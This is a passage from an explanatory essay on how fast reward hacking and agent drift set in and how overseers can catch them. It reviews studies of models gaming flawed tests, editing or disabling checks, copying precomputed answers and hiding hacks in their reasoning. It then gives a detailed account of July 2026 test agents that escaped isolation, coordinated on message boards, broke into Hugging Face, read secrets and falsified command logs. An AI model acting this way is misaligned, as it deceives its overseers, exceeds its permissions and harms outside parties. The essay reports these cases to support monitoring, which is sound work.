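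Reward hacking also appeared faster when the legitimate task was harder. "Silver" appeared in half the texts after 38 steps when the model earned the ordinary reward only by satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the model could gradually improve on seven rules. Even when an answer could not score higher on the legitimate task, it could still score higher on the hidden one. In one comparison, an instruction not to write about metals brought the takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them.

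The researchers also looked for a warning sign and found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff, which leaves about half a minute to respond. This timing was to be expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The variance therefore peaks when about half of the answers already contain the hack.

### Hacks against a judge with known tastes

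Reward hacking began at a much wider range of points in training when a judge scored the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In each of eight settings, they combined one task with one of four artificial preferences in the judge, which favored certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or answers that praise themselves.

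Hacking appeared in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the shortcut became at least 40 percent more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the preferred format, which was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the other three shortcuts. A hack that takes skill may therefore become common more gradually, as the model learns to carry it out.

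The start of a slow rise is also harder to identify. Wang and colleagues applied 12 pairs of thresholds to each run and took the most common result as the onset. For the format hack, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443.

For the first 60 steps of these runs, the researchers divided the odds of finding a shortcut in good answers by the odds of finding it in the rest. On the instruction task, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Preferred words had a ratio of 1.09, and hacking began at step 116. Within each task, the three onsets followed the order of this ratio exactly, with the highest ratio first. Chance would produce this match in both tasks about 1 time in 36. A shortcut that often appears in good answers seems to get rewarded along with them.

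A development team could rarely use this sign, because it would need to know which shortcut to count. The sign also appeared only eight steps before the earliest onset.

### Two models out of eight

Experiments with planted preferences do not show whether a model will find a loophole that depends on understanding its situation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small experiment with a number puzzle. The model must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. A hack is an answer that passes the test in the edited files but does not solve the original puzzle. Because arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers could count hacks exactly without using that count in training.

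Only two of the eight off-the-shelf models, which had three to eight billion parameters, learned to hack during training. The other six got better at the puzzle, though the same loophole was open to them throughout.

Next, the researchers began by fine-tuning the six honest models on worked solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, including those in which o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it was stuck. These cheats made up about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 examples, or roughly 190.

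Reinforcement learning then amplified this small share. All the models started with almost no hacking, and where it increased, the rise began within 100 steps. The hacking rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20 percent in two smaller models, and Llama 3.1-8B barely hacked.

A further experiment held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks. Llama 3.2-3B, one of the two models that had stayed below 20 percent, now reached a hacking level of about 80 percent whether hacks made up 5, 10 or 20 percent of the examples, though it got there sooner when the share was larger. In two other small models, a larger share also raised the final level of hacking.

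The examples seem to have taught a particular method of hacking as well as a tendency to hack. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered hacking without examples, instead changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

Around the time hacking began, the share of puzzles the models solved leveled off or fell. The test that supplied the reward could not detect this, so a team would need a second, more reliable check. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. They could make that correction without time pressure because the training run had not started.

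### What changed before the hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked inside one training run for changes that came before the hacks. They call the flawed test a proxy because it stands in for what the developers want. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a programming model with 14 billion parameters, which they trained on about 3,200 competition problems. The proxy tests were incomplete and had three known weaknesses. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

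At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and candidate solutions, some of them hacks. They asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and, if it would pass despite being wrong, how. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. When the researchers reduced the grades to high or low, human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of a sample. The researchers also looked for signs of the same three abilities in the model's internal activity. They used 0.25 as the threshold for the onset of each ability in the model's replies.

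| Ability | Step of onset in replies | Step when it was detectable in internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Recognizing what the proxy would accept | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning about how to exploit the gap | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164, when at least 25 percent of the model's own answers were hacks in two evaluations in a row for the first time. The share of hacks then approached 65 percent. Success on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent while success on the proxy tests rose to 86 percent.

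Beigi and colleagues also combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known hacks on which the model did well on all three questions. This score passed 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Checkpoints with a high score that were hacking less than 5 percent of the time averaged 37 percent hacks 20 steps later, compared with 25 percent for checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking 15 to 30 percent of the time.

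The model's written reasoning left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when asked directly.

Correcting the tests quickly reduced hacking but did not remove the model's tendency to hack. At step 180, the researchers replaced the proxy with the complete tests in a copy of the run, and hacking fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps, while the combined score hardly changed. After 80 steps of training with the complete tests, they brought the flawed tests back, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A team that based its review schedule on the first drift would have checked far too rarely to catch the second.

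### Does the same sequence occur elsewhere?

The order in the table is less certain than the exact step numbers make it look. The questions test whether the model can recognize a hack it is shown, which is usually easier than inventing one. We would therefore expect recognition to come first even if the model did not need it to hack. A stricter or looser threshold for any one ability would also change the gaps.

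In one example from the run, the model was already hacking a problem at step 40, well before step 164, but in its reasoning it treated the result as a valid solution. By step 140 it wrote that the same kind of answer did not solve the problem but would pass. The three abilities therefore came before *frequent* hacking, but not before the first hack. Between steps 40 and 140, the model seems to have developed an accurate understanding of what the hack did.

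There is some evidence that the abilities cause hacking. Suppressing the matching patterns in the model's internal activity reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary programming skill. But the model also failed more of the exploitable tasks in ordinary ways, so suppression did not replace the hacks with honest solutions.

Beigi and colleagues trained other models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, but they report timings only for the 14-billion-parameter model and give only final scores for the others. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with little understanding of the proxy and little hacking, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama and OLMo models of similar size ended with a lot of both. This suggests that understanding the proxy and hacking it occur together in many models, at least on programming problems with these particular weaknesses,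 but the final scores don't show which came first.

The "silver" experiment shows that this sequence is not a general rule. Nobody told the model about the hidden reward, and it could not have worked out from its task that the word was rewarded, yet the hack spread in about 20 steps. The sequence probably applies to hacks that require the model to understand a test. A team that watched only for that understanding would miss simpler hacks.

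### When hacking spreads to other behavior

Anthropic reported in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that hacking on practice problems had spread to other behavior, which makes it more serious. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic gave a model knowledge of several hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its earlier training, and then trained it on coding tasks used for the company's real products. Models that discovered the hacks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The misbehavior included helping malicious users and sabotaging code meant for safety work, according to Khalifa and colleagues.

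Anthropic's models and training details are private, so the three researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack in most runs. In the other, the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then hacked reliably, while neither GPT-OSS model ever did.

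The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the document version, the hacking models misbehaved in 6 to 13 percent of cases, averaged over six evaluations. Most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague. In the worst run, the model failed it 65 percent of the time, which accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in its average. Two of the four models also misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's report. Hacking may therefore not have caused all the misbehavior in their runs.

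Most of these runs cannot show when the misbehavior began relative to the hacking, because the researchers tested each at one checkpoint, just after hacking had peaked. In the programming run that Beigi and colleagues followed, the combined score rose about 40 steps before hacking and about 45 steps before misbehavior on questions unrelated to code. The gap of about five steps between hacking and misbehavior is too small to settle which came first, but it leaves little time to watch hacking develop and still step in before anything else goes wrong.

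Efforts to limit the spread have had mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues found that their number-puzzle models also cheated more on ordinary programming exercises. In Qwen2.5-7B, cheats rose from 3 percent of passing answers to 38 percent, and penalizing hacking during training brought this down to 15 percent. They also told the model during training that it could use the loophole, then left out that permission afterwards. The model hacked almost constantly during training but hardly ever without the permission.

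Training can hide the evidence of reward hacking without stopping it. When Golechha and colleagues increased the penalty on the larger Olmo model for moving away from its original behavior, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem.

### From steps to hours

To compare these runs with a human review schedule, we need to know how long each training step takes. Few papers report this directly, but some give enough information to estimate it.

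| Experiment | Steps to onset | Time per step | Time to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, "silver" with all rules averaged | 58 | Under 18 seconds | Under 18 minutes |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning on some hacks | Under 100 | At most about 6 minutes | At most about 10 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 68 to 478 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Beigi and colleagues | 164 | Not reported | Unknown |

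The second row is an upper limit, calculated by dividing the 60 hours that the longest experiment took on two graphics processors by the roughly 625 steps in a run.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on programming problems and the computing time they used, which provides a better yardstick. On four graphics processors, a step took about 50 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.8 minutes for one with 4 billion. At the slower pace, a run left alone from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. would complete about 250 steps, enough to include four of the seven onsets in the last two rows of the table.

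In the 14-billion-parameter run, sustained hacking began 61 steps after the model started reasoning about exploits. At the same pace of 3.8 minutes a step, a rough estimate of the warning time is just under four hours, though a model of that size would probably run more slowly on the same equipment. If a team needed a day to act while the run continued, no check would give it enough warning.

Earlier runs give a team only a rough estimate of when reward hacking will begin in the next one. Deng and colleagues repeated eight training setups ten times each. When they used five runs of a setup to estimate the typical onset in the other five, they were off by 24 percent on average and by 45 percent for one setup. How often a model hacked before training was not enough to determine the onset either. Reordering the problems alone could nearly double the time to onset. The researchers built a simulator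 to predict such differences in advance.

### Loopholes by design

These experiments measure how fast hacking spreads once a model has stumbled on a loophole, though even that speed depends on how easy the loophole was to find. We can't infer from them how often hacking occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers built the loopholes or chose tests they knew to be weak.

The hacks in o4-mini's solutions, though, arose without anyone planting them and got through a filter of the kind that many developers use. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes another unplanned case, in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI had trained a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained newer models on some of those answers, and the habit spread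 through several versions of ChatGPT. Because the drift carried over from one model to the next, people had more than one training run in which to catch it. It was also harmless and hard to miss, unlike a program that quietly fails to do its job.

Many models never hacked, which is a more serious challenge to the claim that hacking is inevitable. Six of the eight puzzle models did not exploit an open loophole, and neither did both GPT-OSS models after being trained on thousands of documents about hacks. Some of them might have found it in a longer run, since the word "Tuesday" still appeared in fewer than half the stories after 100 steps and one judge's bias went unexploited until step 478. But most of the puzzle models were improving at the real task, and a hack adds less reward when training already rewards honest progress.

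A model that resists reward hacking in one setting does not reliably resist it in another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, after fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited new loopholes about 25 percent of the time without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5 percent of the time. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent of them. The clearest case is Llama 3.1-8B, which hardly ever cheated on the number puzzle, even after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, but hacked 48 percent of its answers by the end of training on the flawed programming tests.

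## Optimization within a single session, without further training

A model can also learn to earn a higher score while its parameters stay fixed, a process called in-context optimization. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to speed up a slow function. The model edits the code, runs a timing script, reads the result and tries again. Each attempt and its result go into the context, the text the model reads before it writes more. By the tenth attempt, the context contains the nine earlier ones with their timings, so the model can repeat what helped and drop what did not. When the programmer closes the session, the context is gone, and the next session starts with the same model.

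Developers call a model an agent when it works in such a loop with tools that act on files or other programs. As in training, variations that score well persist, but in the context rather than in the parameters. The software around the model can add to the pressure for a high score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a system can exploit a flawed score by changing the model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, or revising a stored prompt. Selection requires no learning by the model. If a program collects twenty solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a solution that exploited a flaw in the test whenever that solution scores highest.

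### Refining a product or a plan

Alexander Pan and colleagues described two mechanisms behind this problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In output refinement, the model keeps revising one product in response to feedback, while in policy refinement it changes how it does the task. For instance, an agent paying a bill might read an error message about a low balance and then move money out of an account it had no permission to touch.

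Their best-known example of output refinement is a model that rewrites tweets to attract more engagement. A separate group, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), report in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the tweets became more toxic as engagement from a simulated audience rose. The engagement score did not penalize toxicity. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, attribute such side effects to ambiguous goals and incomplete feedback, which leave out constraints that a person would take for granted.

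In the tweet example, the score did not measure the harm. Pan and colleagues also tested whether the score itself could diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure. They used 23 college application essays and two copies of the same model. One copy judged an essay against written criteria and suggested changes, and the other rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. Human graders then scored every version by the same criteria without knowing its history.

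With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores ended up well below them and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and the human scores for its later versions were rising.

The researchers also asked a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 to score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the history. This suggests that the inflated scores came largely from the history the two copies shared, and that a copy of the same model from outside the session could have caught them.

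The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and on tasks where quality is less a matter of taste than it is in essays. *COBALT* (2026) tested recent models on programming tasks with some faulty test cases. The models could not change the tests, and in many cases they fitted their code to the incorrect feedback.

### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Its four kinds of work are processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged data sets. Each has six steps, and an agent gets 15 minutes per task. The available shortcuts, such as reading the grading script, are common in real test systems. The study covered 13 models from 2024 and 2025, five of which appear below.

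| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often than the standard tasks. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, while the shortcuts were the same. Training also affects how often a model exploits tasks. DeepSeek-V3 shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero, but its later training relied much less on reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was only 0.6 percent.

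A model can find and use an exploit in almost no time. One task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the folder, found a file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two calls. The answers were correct, so checking the result would not have revealed the copying.

Thaman also joined the steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needed the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to length four, jumped at length five, and then leveled off or dipped slightly. This pattern seems consistent with drift within a session, but some increase would occur without drift because a longer chain offers more places to cheat. If an agent had a constant 1.7 percent chance of cheating at each step, 3.4 percent of two-step chains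 and 8.2 percent of five-step chains would contain an exploit, and the measured average at length five was 8.1 percent. However, a constant chance would not produce a sudden jump, and the rate would exceed 11 percent at length seven.

Thaman attributes the jump to what each step involves. The agent can check its own output in the first four steps. At the fifth, the grader starts testing on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer be sure that honest work will succeed. The sixth step is similar, which fits the leveling off. The jump appears in all four kinds of work, but the first hidden test comes at step five in each of them, so the results cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the test.

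Moving the hidden test to the second step would be a better way to find out. The closest existing evidence comes from chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, where exploits also became more common in longer chains but reached only 2.3 percent at length five. Length therefore probably has a modest effect of its own. Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, or 65 in all, so an average of 8.1 percent corresponds to about five chains.

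### Agents that refuse and act anyway

An agent may also abandon a limit it has stated itself. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and limited each session to ten turns. In one task, they asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) also used their tools. In the session the researchers describe most fully, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and finally tried to run code to remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this pattern safety drift, in which an agent says it intends to stay safe but gradually moves to unsafe action.

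The rate of four in seven is weak evidence of gradual drift. It rests on one session per model, and any use of a tool counted as a violation, so an agent that only read the file scored the same as one that tried to delete the record. The score for refusing covered both the opening plan and the final answer, so it does not show which came first. Yu and colleagues say that their measure does not directly capture drift over time.

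In three of the four sessions, the agent also made the same tool call at least three times in a row. Llama-3.1 got stuck in the same way on a harmless request to calculate an average profit. These agents may simply have lost track of what they were doing in a loop that kept running after they had refused. If so, the correction is easy and has no lag, because the software can end the session when the agent refuses.

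Yu and colleagues propose a broader check that compares each action with the agent's earlier statements before the action runs. When they replayed the recorded failures, the check flagged all of them in time. But this test was easy to pass, because the check reused the detection rules from the software that had scored the sessions.

### Drift by the step and by the hour

Sessions on larger tasks last long enough for a person to intervene, at least in principle. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 kinds of software from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. A typical run took two to four hours. The agents could repeatedly run a visible set of tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

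In one run, OpenAI's Codex went from honest work to a complete exploit while writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. It first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new program only looked up the stored answers, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding search program chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher. The genuine compiler still existed, so anyone who had run a hidden test could have gone back to it.

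Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. Weaker models passed the visible tests about as often as stronger ones but had larger gaps, so much of the gap probably reflects poor programming. The gap is still a good measure of what an overseer would miss by relying on the visible tests.

Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in some setups it widened late in the run. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues has clearer figures. It gave models 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the real goal was faster training of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. Some of this difference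 did not come from gaming the score, because a program can run faster without speeding up the training of the whole model.

The same study tested a way to correct the agent as it worked. At certain points, the model reviewed its session history for signs of exploitation, and any warning was added to its next instructions. The table shows how many runs ended with a visible improvement but no real one. The second set of tasks included scheduling and packing problems.

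| When the model reviewed its session | Graphics programs | Scheduling and packing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After about 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After about 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After about 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps helped, but reviewing 10 or 20 percent did not, for no obvious reason. Reviewing every new best score gave the best result on one set of tasks and the worst on the other. A team could not count on either schedule to work on other tasks. The reviewer had also read the whole session, like the judge whose scores rose in the essay experiment. A reviewer that had not read it might have done better.

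### Audits and logs after the session

A periodic audit will rarely catch a session this short in progress. If an auditor checks once a week, the chance is about 1 in 42 for a given four-hour session. An auditor who reads about the session afterward is too late to prevent anything the agent did to files, accounts or other computers.

An audit can still protect later sessions. Because every session starts with the same model, past sessions are representative of future ones as long as the tasks stay similar. If 6.5 percent of sessions contain an exploit, the average in one of Thaman's comparisons, a random sample of 45 logs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one log with an exploit. At a rate of 0.8 percent, the auditor would need about 370 logs for the same chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes an exploit when reading it.

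Near misses are easy to record. Thaman's system logged every command, every file that the agent read or wrote, and every attempt to reach a forbidden location. When the system blocks such an attempt, the log records the near miss automatically, whereas a pilot has to decide to report one. But someone still has to read the logs. Among models that displayed their reasoning, 72 percent of exploit episodes contained an explicit justification, often that the shortcut saved time. A search for admissions of cheating could miss many of these justifications, and the other 28 percent of episodes contained no explicit justification.

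A log kept by the surrounding software is more reliable evidence of what an agent tried than a log kept by the agent. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents improve machine-learning programs until their time runs out. Their instructions tell them to record each attempt themselves, but nothing forces them to do it.

### What disappears when the session ends

A user who notices that an agent is copying answers from a metadata folder can tell it to stop. The instruction enters the context, and the agent may well follow it for the rest of the session, but the next session starts without it. The FAA's warning to controllers was also short-lived, but it lasted almost six months.

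A correction lasts only if someone puts it where it will affect later sessions, such as in standing instructions, a stored memory, further training or the environment. This is the closest equivalent to changing an organization's culture, but it can take effect much faster, since a developer can edit an instruction in minutes and every later session will receive it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play puzzle games in which they could read a hidden solution or exploit a bug. The models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told explicitly not to hack, but instructions did not eliminate cheating. Changes to the environment worked better in Thaman's benchmark. Removing unnecessary files, protecting the grader, varying file names and verifying intermediate steps together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8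 percent. The agents still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before the changes.

The loss of context also has a benefit, because it erases the drift along with the correction. At Alaska Airlines, each longer maintenance interval became the starting point for the next extension, but an agent without memory starts every session at the same distance from the limit. The agent keeps the same tendencies, however, and may find the folder of answers again if it is still there.

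Memory that carries over between tasks weakens this reset. Roth and colleagues had five models play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with full memory of the earlier games. A file elsewhere on the system contained the answer. Two models never opened it. The other three often played several games before first opening it, and almost always opened it again after that. The model now had the file's location in its memory, which is a plainer explanation than the researchers' description of hacking as "addictive".

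Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of discovering an exploit in any session and always reuses one it remembers. The chance that a session contains the exploit stays at 10 percent if the agent has no memory between sessions, but rises to 65 percent by the tenth session if it does, even though the model has not changed. Because this drift builds up across sessions, an auditor has more time to notice it. If the memory is stored as text, the auditor can also read it and delete the entry.

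Messages between agents remove this time for correction. If only one session in 1,000 would uncover a shortcut, a single agent would need 1,000 sessions on average to find it. With 1,000 agents working at once, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will find it in its first session. If the agents can message one another, as they did in an incident in July 2026, the agent that finds it can immediately tell all the others. Ending that agent's session would then achieve little, because the others would still have the message.

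## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how long they took to detect

The agents that messaged one another in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI used to judge what safeguards its models needed. OpenAI intended each agent to attack a practice target with no connection to the internet or to other agents. Instead, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face cut them off within three days. OpenAI took another week to discover that the intruders were its own agents, though its logs had shown signs of trouble since April.

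Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report includes a table of events with times to the minute in UTC. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked, so the history of detection relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

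### Five days in July

OpenAI started the tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95 percent of those later involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. By 17:00 on 8 July, some agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. At about 23:00, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas, which started the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly ten a minute.

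The agents first obtained private data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face at the time, and METR found that the share passed 90 percent within hours. The agents began running their own commands there at 16:07 and had administrator-level control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, two-thirds of them on the Saturday and Sunday.

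Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alarms during the attack, but nobody connected them or rated them as serious while it was spreading. The company cut off the agents' access on the Monday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but the company did not know then whose they were. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

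### Eighty-two days of earlier signs

The table combines the two accounts and counts days from the first theft of production data.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to OpenAI's shared service, the first known case | 82 before |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there asking other agents for a missing file | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at about this time | 46 before |
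| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff take the overloaded service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face production data | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 after |
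| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 after |

The file of 20 April would probably have meant little at the time. The message of 12 May is a better starting point, because an agent that OpenAI had meant to isolate was asking others for help. The boundary is harder to place. On 13 May, an agent used someone else's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file there. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project wrote files to Hugging Face's public site without permission, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting those agents with the July attack. If the boundary is any unauthorized act on another company's site, the agents crossed it on 13 May, a day after the first message. If it is the break-in to production systems, the events of 13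 and 26 May were near misses.

People at OpenAI looked at the behavior at least three times before the break-in, and found something wrong each time. In May, a team saw an agent using the message board and others on the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline that day, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used.

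All three observations came early enough to be useful, since each left days or weeks to act and OpenAI could stop a test within hours. In May the company had a record of the activity, people who had noticed it and 46 days before the break-in, but nobody stopped the activity. That interval is close to the six weeks between United's near miss at Dulles and the TWA crash, and in both cases the warning did not reach anyone beyond the people who already had it. On 27 June the staff on call did have the power to act, but they accepted what they saw. Even in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

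### The second approach took sixty hours

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, it erased the agents' messages. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and the first new message appeared that afternoon. The break-in came about 60 hours after that message and about 60 days after the first message in May.

OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had trained the agents that started the new board during the weeks when the old one was in use. Erasing the earlier agents' messages did not undo what the model had learned in training. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when reward hacking returned much faster than it had first appeared.

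The factor of 24 between the two intervals is only suggestive, because the conditions differed. The July agents had been set hacking tasks, while the May agents were mostly looking for missing files. Most of the July agents also ran on the persistent experimental model, and far more agents may have been running at once. Even so, a review schedule based on the first interval would have been far too slow for the second. If staff needed about five and a half hours to act on a finding, a weekly review would have had roughly a 1 in 3 chance of coming in time, while at least two daily reviews would have come early enough for staff to act.

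The five and a half hours start at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, with the alert that led staff to stop the tests. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitor. At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge OpenAI had set it, and three minutes later staff began stopping the runs. A delay of a few hours would have been short in any of the aircraft or shuttle cases, but some of the most serious damage to OpenAI's own network happened during this one.

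When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data, it didn't yet know about its part in the attack. On 20 July it wrote again to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack.

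OpenAI says that a monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left time for a response as quick as the one on 19 July. But OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, after studying the incident for weeks, and the June alert had given two weeks' notice without leading to a stop.

### Easy to notice, expensive to understand

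METR received data from the part of the shared service that the agents used as their main board. That part held about 20 million entries by 20 July, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent. METR's impression from an initial inspection was that fewer than 5 percent of the rest looked like legitimate use. Someone who read ten random entries during the attack would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong, even without a monitor.

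Working out what the agents were doing took much more effort. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and used roughly $400,000 of computing to run AI agents that read them. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under investigation had also made the record show a command other than the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but could not rule out subtler ones.

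An overseer can decide whether to stop a test without most of that understanding. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, which was enough to justify a pause.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

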